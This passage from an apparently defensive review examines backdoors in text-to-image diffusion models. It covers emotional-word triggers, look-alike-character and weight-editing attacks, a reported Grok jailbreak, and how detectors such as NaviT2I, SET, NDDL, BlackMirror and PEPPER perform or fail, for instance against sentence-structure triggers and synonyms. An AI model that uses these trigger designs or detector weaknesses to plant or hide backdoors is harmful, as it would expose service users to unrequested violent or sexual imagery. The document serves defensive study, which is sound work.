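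The 44.19% figure dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to the filters available in 2026. Owners can now use vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together and can explain their answers, but these have not solved the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined the reasons such models gave for their verdicts on memes and found that they missed coded hate, misread the context and overreacted to particular words. Some reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Beyond Hate* (2026) explains that the hateful meaning often comes from combining a picture and a caption that would each be inoffensive alone. A meme like Pepe the Frog can be hateful without a caption, so detecting it requires knowledge of the character's history, and new memes keep appearing.

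Many people share an understanding of what a meme means, but the pictures that would most distress a particular person may depend on that person's past, which can't be learned from the picture. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), researchers asked people to rate how harmful they found a generated picture and, separately, how harmful other people would find it. Having both ratings makes it possible to distinguish a person's own reaction from their guess about other people's.

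Most filters learn from labels that combine several people's opinions, which hides rare reactions. If a picture distresses one viewer in 20, a panel of five people will nearly always vote that it is harmless, and the filter learns to let it through. Lowering the filter's threshold for blocking would not help much, because the owner would have to block a great many ordinary pictures to protect each viewer from the few that affect them. A service could let users choose subjects they never want to see. That would protect people who know what upsets them and are willing to disclose it, though a list of such subjects would be sensitive information.

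An attacker targeting a specific group would therefore be more likely to get past a filter with a picture that looks unremarkable to other people. But such a picture would also be less certain to hurt anyone, since the viewer's current symptoms may matter more than what the picture shows.

### Telling tampering from accident

Even if a user reports a violent picture from a harmless prompt, the owner still has to find out whether somebody tampered with the model, because untampered generators sometimes produce such pictures too.

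The best-known case is Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image generator based on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Fortune (2024) reports that Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission in March 2024 after raising concerns for three months. He warned that the product could "add harmful content despite a benign request from the user". Some of the pictures for the prompt "car accident", for instance, included a sexualised woman. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* adds that the prompt "pro-choice" produced violent scenes involving infants. Tom's Hardware journalists also got offensive pictures in their own tests (*Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*).

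None of these reports suggests that anyone planted a backdoor. More likely, the training data linked the words with violent images, or the software rewrote the prompts badly. To a user, however, "pro-choice" behaved much like a trigger, because a short, ordinary phrase led to violent pictures the user had not asked for.

Researchers have found similar behaviour in open models. *ART* (2024) describes a system in which one language model writes prompts and others check that the prompts are harmless. The prompts led Stable Diffusion models to produce unsafe pictures in several categories. Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced sexual pictures even though its developers had filtered such material out of the training data. The system deliberately searches for harmless prompts that produce unsafe pictures, so it doesn't show how often a typical user would run into one.

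The problem persists in commercial products, although the latest case is closer to a jailbreak. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the security firm Mindgard got sexual and bloody pictures from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, with a simple prompt that never explicitly requested them. The same technique had already worked on ChatGPT. The prompt was designed to get past the safeguards, but it shows that in July 2026 a widely used generator could produce gore without an explicit request.

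One violent picture is weak evidence of tampering. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor triggered by a certain word, and that the word produces a violent picture 80% of the time in a backdoored model and 1% of the time in an untampered one. If a user types the word and gets a violent picture, the probability that the model has a backdoor rises from 0.1% to only about 7%. It stays low because untampered models are so much more common that they produce most of the violent pictures.

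If the same word produces three violent pictures in a row, a one-off accident is very unlikely. This does not prove tampering, because a word can also pick up a violent association from ordinary training data. The owner can distinguish between these explanations by running the prompt many times on both the suspect model and a clean copy, ideally with the same starting noise. If 40 of 50 pictures from the suspect model are violent, compared with one of 50 from the clean copy, something changed between the two versions.

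Even then, the change might not be deliberate. Somebody may have fine-tuned the model on a carelessly chosen set of pictures in which a certain word often appeared beside violent scenes. Several further signs would point to intent:

- the violence appears only when the prompt contains an invisible or look-alike character, which ordinary captions rarely include;
- the pictures resemble each other closely across different starting noise, as if the model had learned them from a small set;
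- the word has no sensible connection with what appears;
- the training records contain pictures or captions that nobody can account for.

An emotional trigger weakens several of these signs. People use sad words about sad events, so an untampered model could easily have learned to draw bleak scenes when a prompt contains sad words. Newer generators may do this more readily because they are better at interpreting figurative language. Leng and colleagues gave four generators a crude slang description of an unpleasant place. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster version drew the words literally, while two models that combine language and image generation drew filthy, run-down surroundings. If such a model drew a wrecked street for the prompt "a sorrowful street", most people would reasonably assume it was interpreting the prompt, not that someone had tampered with it.

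Outsiders can rarely tell whether a hosted image generator has been tampered with, because they have no clean copy to compare it with and may not know whether the software rewrote their prompt. The owner's response can also destroy evidence. After the reports about Copilot Designer, Microsoft blocked prompts including "pro choice", though The Decoder (2024) notes that violent car-crash scenes still appeared. Blocking a word protects users quickly but stops anyone outside the company from repeating the test. An owner who suspects tampering should therefore save the model file, the exact prompt after any rewriting, and the starting noise before changing anything.

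## Methods for detecting and removing the trigger

A service owner can compare a suspect model with a clean copy only after finding a prompt that activates the backdoor. Most newer defences therefore act on each prompt as it arrives, either holding back suspicious prompts or rewording every prompt. Some of these defences need access to the model's internals, while others need at most the prompt and the picture.

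Researchers mostly test these defences on the same few backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. Rickrolling is the look-alike-character attack by Struppek and colleagues. BadT2I (2023) retrains the denoiser to respond to a trigger, which is either an invisible character or the sentence "I like this photo." VillanDiffusion (2023) also retrains the denoiser. EvilEdit (2024) edits the model's weights directly, for example so that the prompt "beautiful cat" produces a zebra.

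The results often report accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of prompts that a detector classifies correctly. About half of the test prompts contain the trigger, so guessing scores 50%. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one, and guessing again scores 50%. AUROC does not depend on the defender's threshold for an alarm, so a detector can have a high AUROC but poor accuracy if its threshold is badly set.

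### Signals inside the model

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, built a detector called NaviT2I that measures how strongly each word affects the denoiser. It works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the prompt for each meaningful word, with that word blanked out. Words such as "a" and "on" stay in place.
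2. Run the denoiser for a single step on the original and on each copy, with the same starting noise.
3. For each copy, add up how much the activity in the denoiser's layers differs from the original's.
4. Divide this by the distance that the blanking moved the prompt's embedding.
5. Divide the largest result by the average of the lower ones, and raise an alarm if the ratio is unusually high.

For word *k*, the result of step 4 is

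*V*ₖ = change in the denoiser's activity / change in the embedding.

The division is needed because blanking a word like "dog" naturally changes more than blanking a word like "small". A trigger stands out because it affects the denoiser more than its meaning can explain.

One step is enough because the prompt influences the picture mostly in the early steps. The researchers switched between a triggered and an ordinary prompt partway through a generation, and the final picture followed whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt was used for fewer steps.

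NaviT2I averaged 89.3% accuracy and 96.3% AUROC across eight backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It took 1.24 seconds per prompt on one graphics card, compared with about 7.4 seconds for an older detector that runs all 50 denoising steps. Its accuracy was lowest on EvilEdit (71.7%) and the sentence trigger (79.2%). On Stable Diffusion 3.5 with Rickrolling, its accuracy was 88.7% for a backdoor that replaces the whole scene and 74.3% for one that changes the style.

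NaviT2I flags a prompt when its score is more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts. If those scores follow a normal distribution, this threshold will falsely flag about 11.5% of clean prompts.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, disturb the model on purpose and measure its response. Their detector, SET, works on cross-attention, the part of the denoiser that connects regions of the picture with words. For each region, the denoiser gives every word a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes the words' contributions in those proportions:

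response = softmax( λ × scores ) × contributions.

Softmax is the function that turns scores into shares, and λ is normally 1. A larger λ gives nearly everything to the highest-scoring word, while a smaller one spreads the shares more evenly. With only two words, which have scores *a* and *b*, shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ and contributions *v*₁ and *v*₂, the response changes with λ at the rate

*p*₁ *p*₂ (*a* − *b*)(*v*₁ − *v*₂).

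A backdoor that alters a word's score or contribution will usually also alter this rate. SET tries five values of λ between 0.2 and 20 during the first five denoising steps and records how far the response moves. A small network learns the normal range of movement from 1,000 ordinary prompts, and SET flags any prompt outside that range.

SET averaged 84.8% accuracy and 95.1% AUROC across five backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its accuracy was lowest, at 64.9%, on IBA, an attack whose trigger is the structure of a sentence. Its AUROC on IBA was 92.9%, so SET ranked these prompts well, but its decision boundary was in the wrong place.

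SET's accuracy also depends heavily on the number of ordinary prompts used to train it. Its average AUROC was 95.1% with 1,000 prompts, but 61.8% with 800 and 44.5%, worse than guessing, with 1,200. Li, Li and colleagues seem to have chosen 1,000 because it worked best on the backdoors in their test. An owner facing an unknown backdoor can't choose the number this way, so SET may do considerably worse in practice. The mathematical argument for SET doesn't establish that it will work on an unknown backdoor either, because it assumes that triggered and ordinary prompts respond differently to λ and then shows that the difference is measurable.

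NDDL, the detector in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026), learns how a picture normally develops. At each denoising step it summarises the cross-attention, the unfinished picture and the predicted noise. A network trained on ordinary prompts predicts how this summary will change by the next step. The detector then calculates

error = average of ( actual next summary − predicted next summary )²

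and averages the errors over short runs of steps. It raises an alarm if the worst run exceeds a threshold based on ordinary prompts.

NDDL's accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranged from 96.8% to 99% across five backdoors, including the LoRA attack by Lyu and colleagues. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, its accuracy against Rickrolling was 91.2%. All three parts of the summary matter, since cross-attention alone gave only 63.5% accuracy in a test on BadT2I. The detector worked best on steps 16 to 30 of 50, so more than half of the generation has to run before it reaches its highest accuracy, though an owner can still withhold the finished picture.

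### Comparing the request with the picture

Somebody without access to the model's internals can still look for a backdoor by varying the prompt and comparing the pictures. A detector called UFID raises an alarm if the pictures are too alike, which works when a backdoor always produces the same scene. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why UFID fails on subtler backdoors. On the paper's similarity scale, pictures from a Rickrolling backdoor that produced cats scored 0.93, compared with 0.80 for ordinary pictures. Pictures from BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor scored 0.757, close to the 0.748 for ordinary pictures, because everything except the animal still varied.

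BlackMirror compares the objects in the prompt with those in the picture. Suppose someone asks for a dog under an umbrella and gets a cat under an umbrella. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A second model that can interpret images makes several lists of the objects in the picture, and BlackMirror keeps the objects that appear in at least half of them. The comparison then shows that the umbrella matches, the dog is missing and the cat is new.

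A mismatch proves little by itself, since generators often add a tree or leave something out. BlackMirror therefore removes some of the matching objects from the prompt, generates five new pictures and asks the second model whether each contains a cat. It averages the probability of a "yes" answer:

stability = ( *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₅ ) / 5.

It does the same for the absence of missing objects, and raises an alarm if any of these averages exceeds 0.999. A tree that appears by chance will usually be absent from some of the new pictures, while a planted cat keeps appearing. Without this second stage, BlackMirror wrongly flagged 93% of ordinary prompts on average.

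With both stages, BlackMirror caught 95.4% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 15.1% of ordinary ones, averaged over eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a further test with different target content, the rates were 90.1% and 11.0%. It did worst on a backdoor that turned motorbikes into bicycles, catching only 52% of triggered prompts, perhaps because "bike" can mean either. False-alarm rates for individual backdoors ranged from 0 to 28%. Many of the percentages appear to be based on about 25 to 32 prompts, so the individual rates are rough. Each check took about 25 seconds on two graphics cards.

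### How far the results can be compared

The table gives each method's own results. Only the accuracy figures use the same measure, and even those come from different prompts and backdoors.

| Method | Access to internals | Models | Average result | False alarms | Time per prompt | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | Yes | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 3.5 | 89.3% accuracy | 9.3%* | 1.24 s | 71.7% accuracy (EvilEdit) |
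| SET | Yes | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 84.8% accuracy | – | – | 64.9% accuracy (IBA) |
| NDDL | Yes | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 3.5 and others | 98.1% accuracy | – | – | 91.2% accuracy (Rickrolling, Stable Diffusion 3.5) |
| BlackMirror | No | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.4% of triggered prompts caught† | 15.1% | 25.5 s† | 52% caught (motorbike to bicycle)† |

\* Li, Xu and colleagues measured this on Stable Diffusion 1.5. † These figures are not comparable with those in the rows above because the share caught ignores false alarms and the time is for two graphics cards. A dash means the main results give no figure. Averages are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5.

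The three 2026 papers also tested NaviT2I, which allows a fairer comparison. Each row below uses the same prompts and backdoors for both methods.

| Paper | NaviT2I | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Li and colleagues | 77.6% accuracy | SET: 84.8% accuracy |
| *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* | 90.0% accuracy | NDDL: 98.1% accuracy |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | 84.8% caught, 9.3% false alarms | BlackMirror: 95.4% caught, 15.1% false alarms |

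SET and NDDL did better on average, while BlackMirror caught more triggered prompts but also raised more false alarms. However, the developers of each new method designed the test in which it did best, and the choice of test can matter more than the choice of detector. For example, NaviT2I's accuracy against EvilEdit was 71.7% in its own paper, 61.2% in the test by Li, Li and colleagues, and 94.8% in the NDDL paper.

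### Why most alarms would be false

About half of the prompts in these tests contain a trigger, but on a real service the share would usually be tiny. Suppose a service handles 100,000 prompts a day and one in 10,000 contains the trigger. At its average detection and false-alarm rates, BlackMirror would catch 9 or 10 of the 10 triggered prompts. It would also wrongly flag 15.1% of the other 99,990, or about 15,100, so only about one alarm in 1,600 would be real. In the experiment, 85% of alarms were real on average.

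If *p* is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *q* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pr* / ( *pr* + (1 − *p*) *q* ).

The next table keeps the invented service and BlackMirror's detection rate, and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
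|---|---|---|
| 15.1% | about 15,100 | 0.06% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 49% |

At least half of the alarms would be real only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one in 10,000 ordinary prompts. To show with 95% confidence that a detector is this reliable, researchers would have to run about 30,000 ordinary prompts without a false alarm. The main tests of these four detectors used at most about 1,000 ordinary prompts per backdoor.

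Alarms are more likely to be real when the trigger is common. If 1% of prompts contained it, as might happen with an emotional word, about 6% of BlackMirror's alarms would be real. That is still too few to justify blocking every flagged prompt, since the service would refuse about one in seven ordinary requests.

The computing power required is another obstacle. Checking 100,000 prompts a day with BlackMirror would take about 30 two-card machines running around the clock, whereas NaviT2I would need two cards. An owner could run NaviT2I on every prompt and BlackMirror only on those NaviT2I flags. If the two methods erred independently, the false-alarm rate would fall to about 1.4%, and together they would catch about 81% of triggered prompts. In practice, an unusual prompt might well cause both to err.

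Alarms are more useful for investigating a model than for judging a single prompt. If NaviT2I flags nearly every prompt that contains a certain word, the owner has a likely trigger to try on a clean copy. NDDL can also locate the trigger by replacing each word in turn with several words that carry little meaning and checking whether the suspicion score falls. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it identified the exact trigger in 98.8% of cases for single-word triggers and 89.2% for sentence triggers.

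### Rewording every prompt

An owner can also skip detection and reword every prompt in the hope of removing the trigger. This avoids false alarms, but it changes what the model draws for everyone.

In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that makes simple changes to prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. It replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters, swaps some words for synonyms or translations, and introduces small spelling errors, such as "beautful car" for "beautiful car". Without the defence, six triggers worked 99 to 100% of the time. With it, the four from Rickrolling and Textual Inversion never worked, and the two from VillanDiffusion worked 28% and 30% of the time.

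The method did worse when the same group later tested it against EvilEdit with very short prompts. The backdoor still worked 63% of the time, as measured by CLIP, and the FID rose from 12.05 without a defence to 85.11. The spelling errors could also turn "cat" into "car" or "pen" into "pan", so the model drew the wrong thing even without an attack.

In the same test, the backdoor still worked every time when words were replaced only with synonyms. In an example from *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the model still drew the zebra after "beautiful cat" was changed to "pretty neko" (*neko* is Japanese for cat). The backdoor had spread to related words, as with "puppy" and "dog".

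PEPPER uses a language model to reword the prompt with terms that differ in meaning but describe something that looks the same. "Latte", for instance, might become "beige beverage". The language model also adds small details to make the prompt longer. If the denoiser divided its attention equally among the words, a one-word trigger's share would fall from 20% in a five-word prompt to 5% in a twenty-word one. Real denoisers don't divide attention equally, but the calculation shows why a longer prompt might help.

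The table gives the success rates of nine triggers on Stable Diffusion, by CLIP's judgement, when the researchers used 100 everyday photo captions.

| Attack and trigger | No defence | With PEPPER |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, two unusual characters | 50% and 67% | 0% and 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 100% | 81% |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 43% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion, "[V]" | 50% | 17% |
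| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 30% | 0% |
| Textual Inversion, "[V]" | 21% | 0% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 2% | 3% |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 0% | 1% |

PEPPER stopped most of the triggers that were working. The two EvilEdit triggers, "beautiful cat" and "mb pen", almost never worked in full captions, so PEPPER had almost nothing to stop there. In short prompts such as "a photo of beautiful cat", where both triggers worked every time, PEPPER reduced the success rate from 100% to 32% for "beautiful cat" and to 1% for "mb pen".

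PEPPER's one clear failure is the trigger "latte coffee", possibly because a phrase that still makes the model draw a milky coffee remains close enough to the trigger. UFID stopped this trigger completely because the backdoor always produces the same picture, so each defence stops some triggers that the other misses. PEPPER also changes ordinary pictures. With full captions, the FID rose from about 23 to 32 in the Rickrolling tests. The owner has to run a language model on every prompt, though a small open one, Qwen3-8B, did nearly as well as GPT-4.1.

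### Whether they would catch an emotional trigger

None of these six papers tests EmoAttack. Most of the triggers they test are odd characters, invented words or fixed phrases. Two experiments come closer to testing a trigger based on meaning or manner of expression.

Zhai, Li and colleagues tried to use a Biblical writing style as the trigger. The backdoor worked on only 28.5% of prompts in that style and also appeared on 16.3% of ordinary ones. They concluded that the attack had failed and gave no detection score. They suspect that the denoiser is poor at picking up such features of a text. That may not apply to emotion, which a single clear word such as "sad" often conveys.

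The other is the test of IBA by Li, Li and colleagues. Its trigger is the structure of a sentence, so no particular word reveals it. SET had an accuracy of 64.9%, and no other detector did better than 52.1%, which is close to guessing. This shows that good results on fixed triggers don't guarantee good results on less obvious ones. It is weaker evidence about emotional triggers, because IBA was designed to be hard to detect.

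NaviT2I would probably have a reasonable chance of detecting the trigger in "a sad dog", where a single word activates the backdoor. Its accuracy on two backdoors triggered by ordinary words was 94.5% for "kitty" and 71.7% for "beautiful cat". Zhai, Li and colleagues say the detector works on longer triggers partly because attackers usually require all the trigger words to appear together, so blanking one of them switches the backdoor off. A prompt about a lonely, sorrowful dog is harder because "sorrowful" may keep the backdoor active after "lonely" is blanked. An owner could reduce this weakness by blanking all the emotional words at once.

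BlackMirror doesn't depend on how the user expressed the emotion. If "a sad dog" kept producing unrequested blood, BlackMirror would count the blood as a new object and keep the word "sad" in the prompt while removing other things. But it checks only for added or missing objects, patches and styles, so it could miss a threatening posture. It could also raise false alarms, because a clean model may draw nearly every sad scene in dark colours.

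PEPPER rewords a prompt in a way meant to preserve how the picture will look. This conflicts with removing the trigger when the trigger is an emotion the user wants to see, such as sadness. Describing a dog "with lowered eyes and drooping ears" avoids the word "sad", but the phrase's embedding may still be close to that of "sad". Removing the emotion would probably remove the trigger too, but the user would get a different picture.

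Detectors that learn from ordinary prompts may also flag harmless emotional prompts if their training prompts rarely mention feelings. NaviT2I and SET learned what is normal from everyday photo captions, so they might flag an innocent request for a picture of a grieving widow. NDDL used prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection made for text-to-image generators, which are probably closer to what users type. An owner worried about emotional triggers should include many emotional prompts in the clean set.

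Researchers could answer most of these questions without producing disturbing pictures. They could train a model to draw a teapot when a prompt contains sad words, run the detectors on sad prompts with many different wordings, and count the false alarms when the same prompts are given to a clean model.

### Removing the backdoor

Once an owner knows the trigger, the simplest repair is to delete it from prompts. This works for an invisible character, which nobody needs, but if the trigger is a word like "sad", deleting it would spoil legitimate requests and leave "sorrowful" in place. T2IShield, a 2024 detector that also tries to neutralise the trigger, can make unwanted changes too. *PEPPER*, by Chew and colleagues, gives an example in which T2IShield removed the people from a prompt about people skiing.

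Retraining the model can break the link between the trigger and the harmful pictures. Wei and colleagues tested this in *EmoAttack* on their own backdoor, which emotional words activate. Retraining the model on "doleful" repaired its response to that word, but "sad" and "sorrowful" still activated the backdoor. Retraining it on two words also affected its response to a third.

The result for "doleful" shows that a backdoor can remain even when the word in a user's complaint now works normally. The result for two words is more encouraging because it suggests that a repair, like a backdoor, can spread to related meanings. Retraining on a large and varied set of emotional words might therefore fix many that the owner didn't list. But this was a limited test by the people who built the attack, and it does not show what a more thorough repair could achieve.

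Li, Li and colleagues mention two removal methods from 2025. *Sealing The Backdoor* uses distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, to make the altered model forget its triggers. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* works on the model's attention. Such methods try to weaken the link between the trigger and the target content without retraining the whole model. Li, Li and colleagues warn that these methods need access to the model's internals and may make ordinary pictures worse. They give no results for either method, so it is unclear how well these would work on a trigger with dozens of synonyms.

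Removal methods often have to find the trigger first, which is difficult in a text-to-image model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible two-word phrases, and the target content could be anything. Pan and colleagues (2026) instead use STEDF, which examines patterns in a model's weights and denoising steps to tell a tampered model from a clean one. That would be enough for an owner who is willing to discard a tampered model. In the NDDL paper's tests, STEDF also classified individual prompts with an accuracy of 89.3 to 99.3%.

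Discarding a tampered model is often safer than repairing it. An owner who has a clean copy and has checked its origin can use that instead, and repeat any fine-tuning with pictures they trust. This removes the backdoor even if nobody knows the trigger, whereas an owner who retrains the tampered model can't be sure which words still activate it. Repair makes more sense when no clean copy exists or the fine-tuning would be too expensive to repeat. The owner should then test the repaired model with many synonyms of the known trigger, in both short and long prompts, because EvilEdit's backdoor almost disappeared in full captions but still worked every time in short ones.
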